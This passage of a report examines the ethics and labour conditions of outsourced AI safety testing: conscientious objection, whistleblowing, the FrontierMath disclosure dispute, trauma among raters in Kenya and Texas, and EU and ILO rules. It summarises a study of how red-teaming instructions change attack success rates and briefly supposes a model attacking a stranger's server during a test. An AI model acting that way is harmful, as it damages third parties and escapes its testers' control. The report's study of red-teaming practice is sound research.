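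The hardest disagreement is over whether the law should protect people who go public. AIWI wants the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The EU directive already protects it in similar circumstances, but SB 53 and the federal bill do not. The case for protection is strongest when someone can describe a danger publicly without making it worse. The former contractor could tell a newspaper that the system card left out a failed test without revealing any of his questions, but in California he would be taking a legal risk.

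## What should happen when the work conflicts with a worker's values?

A value conflict arises when a worker's instructions clash with the worker's moral beliefs or the ethics of their profession. Testers can face one even when nobody has hidden anything or broken a law. No published code appears to give AI testers a procedure for refusing lawful work. The most developed rules on refusal come from medicine, and they need some changes to fit freelancers.

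### Four conflicts

A worker can object to the content of a task. A devout tester might refuse to write blasphemous jokes, even to check that a model rejects them. (Someone who refuses disturbing material because it is making her ill has a health claim, which her employer should handle separately.)

A worker can also object to the client or to the final use of her work. She may have happily run the same tests for a hospital last month but object to running them for an arms manufacturer or a developer she considers reckless.

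Objections to a release decision arise after testing, when the developer has read the worker's results and releases the model anyway. The worker may be right that the model isn't ready, but she has usually seen only her own part of the evidence.

People who work for several developers are especially likely to disagree with a definition of harm they have to apply, because developers' content policies differ. One developer might allow a graphic murder scene in a novel and another might forbid it. A freelancer who tests both developers' models has to mark the same scene acceptable for one and a violation for the other, whatever she thinks of it. She can turn down a task or a client, but few clients will define harm exactly as she does.

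### Applying someone else's definition of harm

Suppose Amara rates 200 replies from a developer's model. Ten break the developer's policy, but she thinks the policy is too lax and would count 30. If she reports 30, the developer will conclude that its filter lets through three times as many violations as it does. It also couldn't compare her figure with another tester's, because each would be applying their own standard. But if she reports only the 10, the developer may never learn that an experienced tester found another 20 replies harmful.

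She should report 10 and list the other 20 in a separate note, with her reasons. Testers should apply the client's standard, record their dissent separately, and never alter a result to fit their own view. The same applies to a tester who finds a policy too strict and is tempted to let violations pass. For freelancers, the rule works only if the form has a field for dissent and the outsourcing firm is required to pass the notes on.

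Definitions of harm may also influence what testers look for, before anyone rates a reply. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some of the instructions never defined harm, while others listed several categories with criteria for each.

They then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AISI had used with human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest specified questions about making the poison ricin. An AI agent wrote 100 attacks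 from each of the 45 resulting versions and tried each attack on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Some models failed to respond properly, leaving 20,812 usable results. Another AI model scored every reply on the same ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with one, 18.7% without |
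| Worked examples | 21.7% with them, 14.4% without |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Level of detail about the risk | 18.3% for low, 16.1% for medium, 17.3% for high |

The effect of detail depended on the kind of harm. More detail lowered the success rate from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent for harm to autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as a change of the model under attack (1.31).

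The result for definitions is the least certain of the four. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and Feffer and colleagues compared five original sets, some with a definition and some without, that also differed in other ways. They did not add or remove definitions at random. The attackers were AI agents, and people may react differently to a definition. The main patterns did reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

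In this experiment, the attacker received the definition and the scoring standard stayed the same. If people respond as the agents did, a tester who faithfully follows a client's definition may find fewer harmful replies than one who received no definition. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a test that turns up few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. A client could let testers explore without a definition for the first hour, then have them score everything by its policy. This would keep the scores comparable and give Amara a legitimate chance to look for harms the policy doesn't cover.

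A client could also exploit her obedience. A developer might count a threat as harmful only if it names a real person, and then advertise that 99 per cent of its model's replies were harmless. The advertisement would be misleading even though Amara's figures were accurate. She can apply the definition, but she should refuse to let the developer cite her work to support the broader claim. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the full text would help attackers. Readers could then see how narrow the definition was.

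### How medicine limits refusal

Conscientious objection is an open refusal to do a particular task on moral grounds, without sabotage or deceit. A tester who accepts a job she disapproves of and then deliberately does it badly is not a conscientious objector, because she misleads the client into thinking the results are real.

The World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022) lets doctors refuse to provide a lawful treatment only if the refusal does not harm the patient, endanger the patient's health or discriminate against the patient. The doctor must immediately and respectfully tell the patient about the objection and the patient's right to consult another doctor, provide enough information for the patient to do so in time, and keep disruption to a minimum. A separate rule asks doctors to help in emergencies, taking into account their own safety and competence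 and whether other help is available.

Doctors disagree about how far an objector must go in handing over a patient. Some objectors believe that sending a patient to a willing colleague is itself taking part. An earlier draft of the code, which the Protection of Conscience Project reproduces and criticises, required "effective and timely referral to another qualified physician". The final text does not, and the bioethicist Jones approves of the omission in *Conscience Remains the Soul of the Medical Profession*. According to *Conscience at the End of Life*, most national laws that protect objecting clinicians require a prompt referral, but some make no exception for emergencies.

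Critics think that even these conditions allow too much. Savulescu (2006), in *Conscientious objection in medicine*, argued that a doctor's conscience has little place in modern care, and that people unwilling to provide lawful and beneficial treatment "should not be doctors". He would tolerate objectors only where this did not reduce the quality or efficiency of the service. Savulescu and Schuklenk (2016) were stricter in *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying*. They argued that doctors have a monopoly on many services, so a refusal can leave a patient unable to get the service elsewhere. They also argued that medical schools can choose candidates who will do the whole job, because more people want to be doctors than medicine can take, and that employers should write the job's requirements into the contract. Sweden gives employees no legal right to conscientious objection,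 and Savulescu and Schuklenk report that applications to its medical schools have not suffered.

They also apply the argument to their own beliefs. Both think it wrong to destroy spare embryos after fertility treatment when another couple or researchers could use them. But they hold that a specialist who shares this view should try to persuade the patients and then, if the patients insist, destroy the embryos. *Quotas* summarises the views of other critics, who suspect that some objectors are insincere and want to avoid stigma or serve their own interests.

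Snyder Belousek (2026), in *Do not harm*, replies with a distinction from the philosopher Mark Wicclair. A conscience-based refusal rests on the doctor's own deepest moral beliefs, while a profession-based refusal rests on the standards of medicine. A surgeon who refuses a needless and harmful operation on professional grounds protects the patient's health. Snyder Belousek argues that a refusal on grounds of conscience can protect it in the same way. If so, the critics are wrong to say that every objector fails in her duty. He rightly calls this a minimal defence, because it does not justify refusing a treatment that the patient's health requires, which is the critics' main worry. He says most participants in the debate seem to hold a compromise view, which allows refusal under conditions like the World Medical Association's.

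### Does this carry over to a freelancer?

The critics' argument from monopoly is much weaker for AI testing than for medicine. If Amara declines to test a chatbot for an arms manufacturer, the outsourcing firm can usually ask someone else that afternoon, and no patient goes without treatment. The argument is stronger for specialists who are hard to replace. If one of the few virologists able to test a biological safeguard withdraws a week before release, the developer may release the model without the test, so she should declare her objections before the project starts.

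Critics also argue that people choose their profession and can change it. *Conscientious objection to intentional killing* presents this argument and adds that doctors are a privileged group who can usually find other work. Many freelancers can't, and they may have had less choice about the work they took. A medical student knows that doctors prescribe contraceptives, but a freelancer may have accepted "conversation rating" on a platform without knowing what the conversations were about or who wanted the ratings.

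Writing job requirements into the contract, as has been proposed, would help both the outsourcing firm and the worker. The firm could list the kinds of content, client and use it foresees, and the worker could mark those she will not accept. The firm could then require her to do the rest, unless the work changed.

Medicine's conditions for conscientious objection need only modest changes to fit AI safety work. Notice means telling the outsourcing firm as soon as the objection arises. Handover means passing on notes, unreported findings and passwords so that a colleague can continue. In an emergency, such as a model attacking a stranger's server, a tester must stop the test and alert the person in charge before she leaves. She should also report any serious fault before leaving, even if she despises the client, because staying silent would harm users.

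When a worker refuses a task on professional grounds, no colleague should take it over either. If a manager asks Amara, a tester, to change a count of 10 violations to 2, she should not help him find someone more willing. The World Medical Association likewise forbids doctors to certify anything they have not personally verified. Amara's firm should treat her refusal as part of her job, not as an exception made for her conscience.

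The biggest difference is how easily a freelancer can lose her work. Amara could meet every condition and still receive no more tasks. Medicine's rules don't address this, since they mainly protect patients from objectors. An outsourcing firm can reduce the risk by letting workers choose from a pool of tasks without explaining why they skip one, so managers never learn who objected. It should also keep refusals out of performance ratings. If too few people choose an unpleasant but necessary test, the firm can pay more for it. These measures are proposals, and a firm that wanted to punish objectors could still find a way.

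### Knowing the client: FrontierMath

A worker can object to a client or a final use only if she knows about it. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI recruited mathematicians to write problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI models' ability in advanced mathematics. To keep the problems secret, Epoch had contributors sign NDAs and told them not to discuss the problems by email. Many contributors did not know that OpenAI was funding the project and would have access to most of their work.

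Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement in FrontierMath, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on 20 December. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models. On the day of the launch, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. In January 2025 a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that nobody had told the contractors about the funding even in December.

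Epoch AI's accounts of its contract differ. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in reply to the post that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source. Epoch AI later wrote that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements could be true if the contract only stopped it from naming OpenAI. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab. If the contract allowed that, Epoch AI could have told all of them.

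OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI set aside for independent checks. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that this separate set already existed. On 19 January, bruce, who followed the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the project's lead had said it did not exist. Epoch AI later confirmed that it was still finalising the set. OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

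Besiroglu apologised, and Epoch AI changed its rules. It promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish this information. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. The promise applied immediately, because OpenAI had commissioned a further set of even harder problems.

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much harm the secrecy had done. Some believed contributors had wanted to build a warning system for dangerous abilities but had instead helped OpenAI develop them. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test experimental models on them repeatedly and keep whatever raised the score. One contributor doubted a written promise would help much, since nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Another commenter thought informing the world about AI's progress was worth some acceleration.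 Nobody appears to have surveyed the more than 60 mathematicians, so the number who would have declined is unknown. Even a contributor with no objection to OpenAI had good reason to want to know who would own the work.

Before accepting a task, a worker should learn what kind of organisation the client is, what the work is for, who will own and see it, and whether the client may use it to improve a model. A developer may have good reason to hide its name, because rivals could learn what it is about to release. It can ask the worker to sign an NDA first, then name itself and let her decline without penalty. If that is too risky, the outsourcing firm can disclose only the type of client. A mathematician who did not want to work for an AI company would have had reason to ask questions if the firm had told him the client was one. The contract should require the firm to tell workers if the client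 or the purpose changes.

### From a question to a public statement

The proposed sequence below begins with the responses that burden the worker and the client least. A worker should skip steps if waiting would endanger someone.

1. Ask. The worker checks the facts with her manager or the outsourcing firm, because many objections come from a missing explanation. A request for racist insults may turn out to be for a filter that blocks them.
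2. Record dissent. She writes down what she objects to and why, keeps it separate from her results, and sends it to someone who can change the decision. She keeps a copy only if her contract allows it.
3. Seek reassignment. She asks for other work and offers a proper handover.
4. Step aside. If the firm has no other work, she withdraws from this task or project but stays available for others.
5. Resign. She ends the relationship when the objection concerns the firm itself, or when the firm will not let her step aside.
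6. Speak publicly. She does this if the public faces a serious danger and people with the power to act have failed to, or if asking them would clearly be useless. Her legal protection depends on her job and on whom she tells.

Disagreements about a definition of harm should normally end with a record of dissent. A worker who objects to a task's content can usually resolve this by moving to another task, but one who objects to a client may have to leave the project or the firm.

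Release decisions are harder, because stepping aside after the test doesn't affect the release. If the developer has an honest report and accepts a risk that the worker would not, the worker should put her disagreement in writing and let the people responsible decide. If the developer misrepresents her findings, she should ask for a correction. If the developer refuses and the false statement could lead to serious harm, she has a reason to go further.

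### Loyalty to a client and duty to the public

One argument for loyalty is that people who don't share a tester's values still have to rely on her work. If testers put in less effort whenever they disliked a client, neither the developer nor the public could trust the results, whether good or bad. Developers would also give fewer outsiders access. Testers are unelected, while lawful clients answer to courts and regulators, and thoughtful people disagree about military work and how quickly to release new models. Savulescu and Schuklenk want doctors to argue about contested treatments in politics rather than at the bedside, and a developer could fairly ask the same of its testers. A refusal may also leave a model less tested, which is bad for the users the objector wants to protect.

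The worker also has to weigh the interests of the people who will use the model or live with its effects. They cannot inspect the test or hire their own tester. The law may not yet cover the danger, and the regulator may know less about it than she does. She also can't excuse herself by pointing out that hundreds of others worked on the project. Savulescu and Schuklenk give the example of a firing squad whose ten members all hit the prisoner's heart at the same instant. They argue that each member is more than a tenth responsible, and that anyone who believes the prisoner is innocent should put down his rifle, even though the other nine will fire.

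An honest result usually serves both the client and the public. Where their interests diverge, how strongly a worker disapproves is a poor guide to what she should do, because people can feel strongly and be wrong. She owes the client loyalty when it makes lawful choices about what content to allow, whom to sell to and how much risk to accept, although she is free to stop working for it. That loyalty ends if the client wants her to falsify a result or help conceal a serious danger from the people it threatens.

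### A civilian test with a military use

Suppose Jonas, a pacifist, works through an outsourcing firm for a mapping company. The company's model searches aerial photographs for damaged buildings and trapped people after earthquakes, and he tests whether it misses anyone. In his third week, he opens a shared folder and finds a plan for a legal sale of the same model to an army, which would use it to help choose targets for air strikes.

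He first asks about the plan, because armies also do rescue work and the plan might be an abandoned draft. The outsourcing firm confirms that the plan is real and that the client did not think testers needed to know about it.

Jonas now has a professional objection as well as a personal one. All his photographs show earthquakes. A model that reliably finds people under rubble may still confuse a farmer carrying a spade with a soldier carrying a rifle, and his tests cannot show how often. He should state in his report that the tests do not support any claim about choosing targets, and a colleague who strongly supports the army would have to do the same.

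Jonas's pacifism is a matter for his own conscience, and there is a serious argument for staying on the project. If the army is going to use the model anyway, better testing might save civilians. Jonas could reply that his work would also make the weapon more effective and its buyers more confident. Both arguments are reasonable, so the firm should not require him to persuade it before he can leave the project. He records his objection and asks for a transfer.

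Before leaving, Jonas has to deal with one unreported finding. The model sometimes classifies people sheltering under tarpaulins as debris. Reporting this will help the army as well as the rescue teams, but withholding it could leave earthquake victims to die. He reports it, hands over his notes and returns the files. He doesn't delete anything or slip errors into the test set.

The firm has no other project for Jonas and stops sending him work. Salaried staff have more power. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the US Defense Department, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Jonas cannot organise a letter because he does not know who the other testers are. If his contract had required notice of any change of use and payment for work already done, he could at least have left before the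 third week.

He can tell people that he no longer does military work, without naming the client or revealing the plan. His disapproval of a lawful sale does not justify breaking his NDA. But if he learned that the company had presented his earthquake results to the army as proof that the model could safely choose targets, he should first ask the company to correct the claim. If it refused, he would have a danger to report, and he should take legal advice about whom he could safely tell.

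## What do clients and employers owe the people who do this work?

Jonas lost his income because he objected to a client. Safety work can also harm testers who don't object to it, because some tests require them to read or write things that most people would avoid. How much help a tester then gets depends largely on who employs her.

### How testing can harm the tester

Someone who checks whether a model will describe child abuse has to read the description each time it does, then try again with different wording. Content moderators, who decide which posts a social media company should remove, face similar repetition, and most of the evidence about harm to workers comes from them.

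Red-teamers also have to play the abuser. To learn whether a chatbot would help a man groom a child, a tester has to work out what he would ask, how he would disguise his purpose and what he would try after a refusal. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed a red-teamer who had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors use language. They found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about what they had made the model produce. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the guilt and shame that can follow committing, witnessing or failing to prevent an act that violates one's deepest moral beliefs.

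The work may be even harder when the abuse is about the tester's own group. A developer has good reason to want Muslim testers to look for anti-Muslim answers, since they will notice insults that others miss, but those testers then spend days reading abuse about themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) warns that developers can take a community's knowledge without protecting or recognising the people who supply it.

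### What researchers have measured

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many red-teamers become ill. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they surveyed 67 content workers between June and August 2023 and interviewed 22. Most were moderators or data labelers. Only nine of those surveyed did any red-teaming, and only four did red-teaming exclusively.

Participants described intrusive thoughts, guilt and a constant alertness to danger. One participant could no longer watch programmes about crimes against children. But nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average (2.56 on a seven-point scale), and the typical participant rated their sleep between fair and good. People with longer exposure slept worse, although a single survey cannot show which caused the other.

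Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, whereas 61 per cent of the whole group spent 30 to 40. Figures from moderators may therefore overstate the harm to red-teamers from exposure, and they don't measure the effect of playing an abuser. The study also provides little evidence about platform freelancers, because Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies and their suppliers, and everyone surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy.

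The earlier *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that Anthropic told its testers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and encouraged them to take breaks and limit their hours. Anthropic also surveyed workers' well-being, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the survey covered reviewing finished transcripts, not attacking the model.

### Lessons from four professions

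Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) give the most complete set of recommendations in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. They divided red-teaming into four activities, matched each with a profession that does similar work, and searched the published literature for ways people in that profession protect themselves. They did not collect their own data on red-teamers.

| Part of the work | Comparable profession | What the tester can do | What her organisation can do |
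|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | Think of the character as a separate person, and mark the return to her own identity after each session | Hold group debriefings, and provide a separate account or chat program for role-play |
| Imagining who could be hurt | Mental health professionals | Remember the purpose she shares with other testers, and regard thinking like an attacker as a skill | Give each person a variety of projects |
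| Documenting the result | Conflict photographers | Talk to experienced colleagues beforehand, use a short ritual before and after, and watch for changes in her behaviour, emotions, beliefs and body | Employ someone who knows the work and can recognise distress, and present the work as bearing witness to harm |
| Reviewing similar material repeatedly | Content moderators | Shrink images, turn off the sound, and look at good uses of AI too | Offer confidential care from outside the company, exercises that do not require talking, resilience training, paid peer supporters, and news of what her findings changed |

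They also suggest a professional body like the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It could bargain for a minimum recovery time after role-play and help arrange health insurance for people who move between short contracts.

The comparison with actors rests partly on a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. The experiment makes it plausible that role-play can cause harm, but it cannot show what eight weeks of such work would do.

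The evidence for these safeguards is weaker than the long list suggests. In one survey cited by Pendse and colleagues, moderators who talked to coworkers were less distressed, as were those who had mental health services available, but those who used the services were not significantly less distressed. Counselling may still help, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it, but developers should not assume that providing a counsellor's phone number is enough.

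Several of the recommendations also leave the effort to the worker. Imagining a raincoat before a session costs the employer nothing, and a tester who has too many violent conversations to read mainly needs fewer of them. Pendse and colleagues accept that personal strategies must go along with changes to contracts and health benefits. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research worked on both their paper and the one by Zhang and colleagues, so the two are not independent. She also co-wrote the paper by Gillespie and colleagues, which found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

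### Workers in Nairobi and Texas

The best-known case of harm in outsourced safety work involves Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that about three dozen workers had read descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could build a filter. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that they could earn up to $3.74 after tax and that the $12.50 also covered its buildings, benefits and supervisors.

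OpenAI told TIME it had understood that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse any task without penalty, and had a limit on their exposure. The four workers whom TIME interviewed said that counselling was rare and unhelpful, partly because they had to meet demanding targets. Sama disputed this. If the workers were right, OpenAI had relied on protections that did not reach them. A developer can check whether protections reach workers by asking them. Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers in interviews how their organisations protected their mental health.

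Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Some workers lost their jobs, and others moved to projects without the bonus for explicit material. Anyone whose symptoms appeared that summer could no longer have got counselling through the project.

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT through outsourcing firms voted in Nairobi to form a union. In July, former workers on the ChatGPT project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. The main lawsuit was brought by Facebook moderators, who had also worked for Sama. In September 2024, a Kenyan appeal court allowed their case against Meta to proceed, despite Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. According to medical reports filed in the case that December, more than 140 of the moderators had post-traumatic stress disorder. This figure does not show how common the disorder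 is among red-teamers, because the moderators were suing over their treatment and had watched images and video for long shifts.

A case from 2025 shows that similar problems arise in the United States. The Guardian described a technical writer in Texas who accepted a job as a "writing analyst" with GlobalLogic, a supplier to Google, but ended up rating violent and sexual AI-generated material, often with ten minutes for each task. She said that nobody had warned her or asked for her consent, and that she had panic attacks but received no mental health support from her employer.

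The same month, WIRED reported that during a dispute over pay and conditions, GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. Workers GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through another contractor earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

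### What a fair contract would include

Google is right about who signs the employment contracts, but it decides what it wants rated and benefits from the ratings. A developer should pay the costs that its choice of material creates. If outsourcing firms have to cover these costs themselves, the firm that drops counselling can offer the lowest price. The employer should still pay what any employer owes, such as wages and sick pay, and should organise the care.

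The following allocation is a proposal. The rules on who pays do not come from any existing code.

| Protection | What it requires | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | A description of the material, the amount and the possible effects, before the worker accepts | The developer writes it; the outsourcing firm pays for the time needed to read and discuss it |
| Right to skip a task | A skip button that asks for no reason and does not affect ratings, with other work at the same rate | The platform pays for the button, the developer for the lost time |
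| Paid recovery time | Breaks that count as working hours and do not raise the target for the rest of the day | The developer, as a separate item in the price |
| Care after the contract | A therapist of the worker's choice, available for a year after the last task | The developer, through a fund it fills before work begins |
| Fair pay | An hourly wage that covers training, waiting and reporting as well as testing | The outsourcing firm, from a price that the developer has checked is high enough |
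| Freedom to speak to a clinician | An exception in every NDA along the chain | Nobody, apart from the cost of drafting it |

Consent means less when workers lose money by refusing. At Sama, the bonus for explicit material was about $70 a month on top of a basic salary of about $170, so a worker who refused it could have lost nearly a third of her pay. Extra pay for unpleasant work is fair, but a firm should pay it for the whole project, including days when someone skips a task.

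Workers should also be able to change their minds about what they can tolerate. Several people told Zhang and colleagues that they had expected an easy job. One recommended asking new workers what they could tolerate and offering them alternatives. But few people can predict how they will react to their fiftieth conversation about suicide, so the firm should ask again after the first week.

The fund for later care has to exist before the project starts because an outsourcing firm may lose the contract or close. Some moderators avoided counsellors for fear that their employer would hear about it, so an independent provider could run the fund and report only how many people used it. Others worried about traumatising the counsellor, so the provider should choose therapists with experience of such work.

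Pendse and colleagues observe that NDAs usually cover the weaknesses a red-teamer finds but may not cover how the work made her feel. A red-teamer who cannot sleep should not have to work out what that distinction allows her to say. The NDA could state that she may describe her work, including what she read and wrote, to any doctor or therapist who has a duty of confidentiality. The therapist does not need the phrase that defeats a safeguard or the recipe for a poison, so this exception would reveal very little that the developer needs to keep secret.

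### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) gives legal protection to some people who do this work. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through a website or app, wherever the company is based, if the work is done in the EU. A freelancer in Dublin who receives test conversations through such a platform could be covered, but someone doing the same task in Nairobi would not be.

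If the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, the law presumes that she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employment matters for her health because the directive requires platforms to assess the psychosocial risks of their automated systems only for workers who are, or count as, employees. Even then, the assessment covers a timer that rushes her from one violent conversation to the next, but not the violent content itself. General European safety law covers that risk, but it also mainly protects employees.

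Other articles also protect the self-employed. A platform must give workers a private way to contact each other, which would have let Jonas find the other testers on his project. It may not use automated monitoring to process data about their emotional state, so it could not use software that detects distress and orders a break. It would have to schedule breaks for everyone or let people choose their own.

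Article 3 of the EU Platform Work Directive covers intermediaries, including firms in a subcontracting chain between the platform and the worker. People who work through an intermediary must have the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly, and governments must make the firms jointly liable "where appropriate". *Article 3 in the Platform Work Directive*, a journal article, calls this possibly the most ambiguous provision in the directive and expects its effects to differ widely between countries. Poland's draft law goes beyond the minimum by applying the presumption of employment to intermediaries as well, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

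Article 3 helps less when the other firms are above the platform in the contracting chain. In the cooking-assistant example, neither the outsourcing firm nor the developer is between the platform and the dietitian, so on a plain reading Article 3 makes neither liable. An outsourcing firm that employs its testers in an office and assigns their tasks through human managers is probably not a platform.

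Governments had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch reported in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) that Germany and seven other countries had not even published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but a worker normally cannot use a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it.

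### The new labour convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, Co-op News reported in *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. Governments, employers and unions all have voting delegates at the ILO. The United States and New Zealand were the only governments that voted against the treaty, according to the labour law blog OnLabor.

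The final text of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work and applies to both employees and self-employed people. Governments must act to prevent illness arising from platform work, divide responsibility between platforms and any intermediaries they allow, and specify the health and safety duties of "other relevant actors". A government could use that phrase to include the AI developer at the top of a contracting chain. The EU directive leaves that developer out.

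Workers would have the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. That wording fits a courier caught in a flood better than a red-teamer whose distress may build up over hundreds of individually bearable conversations. The Convention also guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, while governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed.

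The Convention does not yet protect anyone. It comes into force a year after two countries have ratified it, and binds only countries that ratify it. In the summer of 2026, Spain's two largest unions were still urging their government to be the first, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *CCOO y UGT presionan a Yolanda Díaz*, and no country appears to have ratified it since. Even if two countries had ratified it in December 2026, it could not apply before December 2027.

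### What the safeguards would cost

Employers may object that good care makes testing too expensive. Suppose a developer pays 40 testers $25 an hour to work with disturbing material for 15 hours a week over eight weeks. Their wages come to $120,000. Fifteen minutes of paid recovery for every hour of testing adds $30,000. If half of them later have eight therapy sessions at $150 each, that adds another $24,000. The safeguards would raise the cost by 45 per cent.

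A large developer can easily afford $54,000. A nonprofit evaluator with a fixed grant of $120,000 could hire only 27 testers instead of 40, and might miss faults that the other 13 would have found. This is a reason for the developer to pay even when someone else runs the test. The costs apply only to work with disturbing material, so Irregular's engineers do not need recovery time after a model breaks into a fictional company.

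Raising low-wage workers' pay costs even less. If Sama had doubled a take-home wage of $2 an hour and passed the increase on to OpenAI, the hourly price would have risen 16 per cent, from $12.50 to $14.50, before any extra tax.

Developers might respond to higher costs by automating more of the work. This would spare testers much of the routine exposure, but Pendse and colleagues warn that it could leave them with the rarest and most disturbing cases. A firm that automates should therefore reduce the hours its remaining testers spend on those cases, even if they see fewer conversations than before.

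### Does insecure work make the findings worse?

Badly treated testers plausibly find fewer faults, but no study appears to have tested this. Red-teaming depends on creativity, and Pendse and colleagues cite research in which persistent, uncontrollable stress reduced creativity. They leave the effect on red-teamers to future research. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement. Others felt pressure to work long hours because their managers measured time or volume. That pressure gives testers a reason to avoid the slow, odd conversations in which new faults might appear.

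Short contracts can also be useful, because they let a developer hire a midwife or a speaker of a rare dialect for a week, and such people may notice faults that permanent staff would miss. Some safeguards could reduce what testers find. One of Zhang and colleagues' red-teamers liked using a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them, but a tester who only runs a list is unlikely to discover an attack that the list's author never thought of.

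Employers should protect testers whether or not it improves the results, just as a laboratory gives its chemists gloves without first checking that gloves improve their research. Better evidence would still help employers decide which protections to pay for first. A developer could hire 200 testers for the same project and pay a randomly chosen half per conversation, with no promise of further work. The others would get an hourly wage, paid breaks and a guarantee of eight weeks' work. The developer would plant 20 known faults in the model, count how many each group found, and ask everyone about their sleep and distress before the project, at the end and three months later.

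## Who should choose, pay and discipline evaluators?

AI developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators, and decide whether to hire them again. No published experiment appears to have measured whether this makes AI evaluations less honest. The best evidence comes from India, where four economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then measured the pollution again.

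### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, let each team audit at most 15 factories a year and could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably making up some of their readings, since factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit and doing one properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

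Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report on a trial with 473 of these factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
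- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but 59 per cent of the repeat measurements exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of work rather than from replacing dishonest firms.

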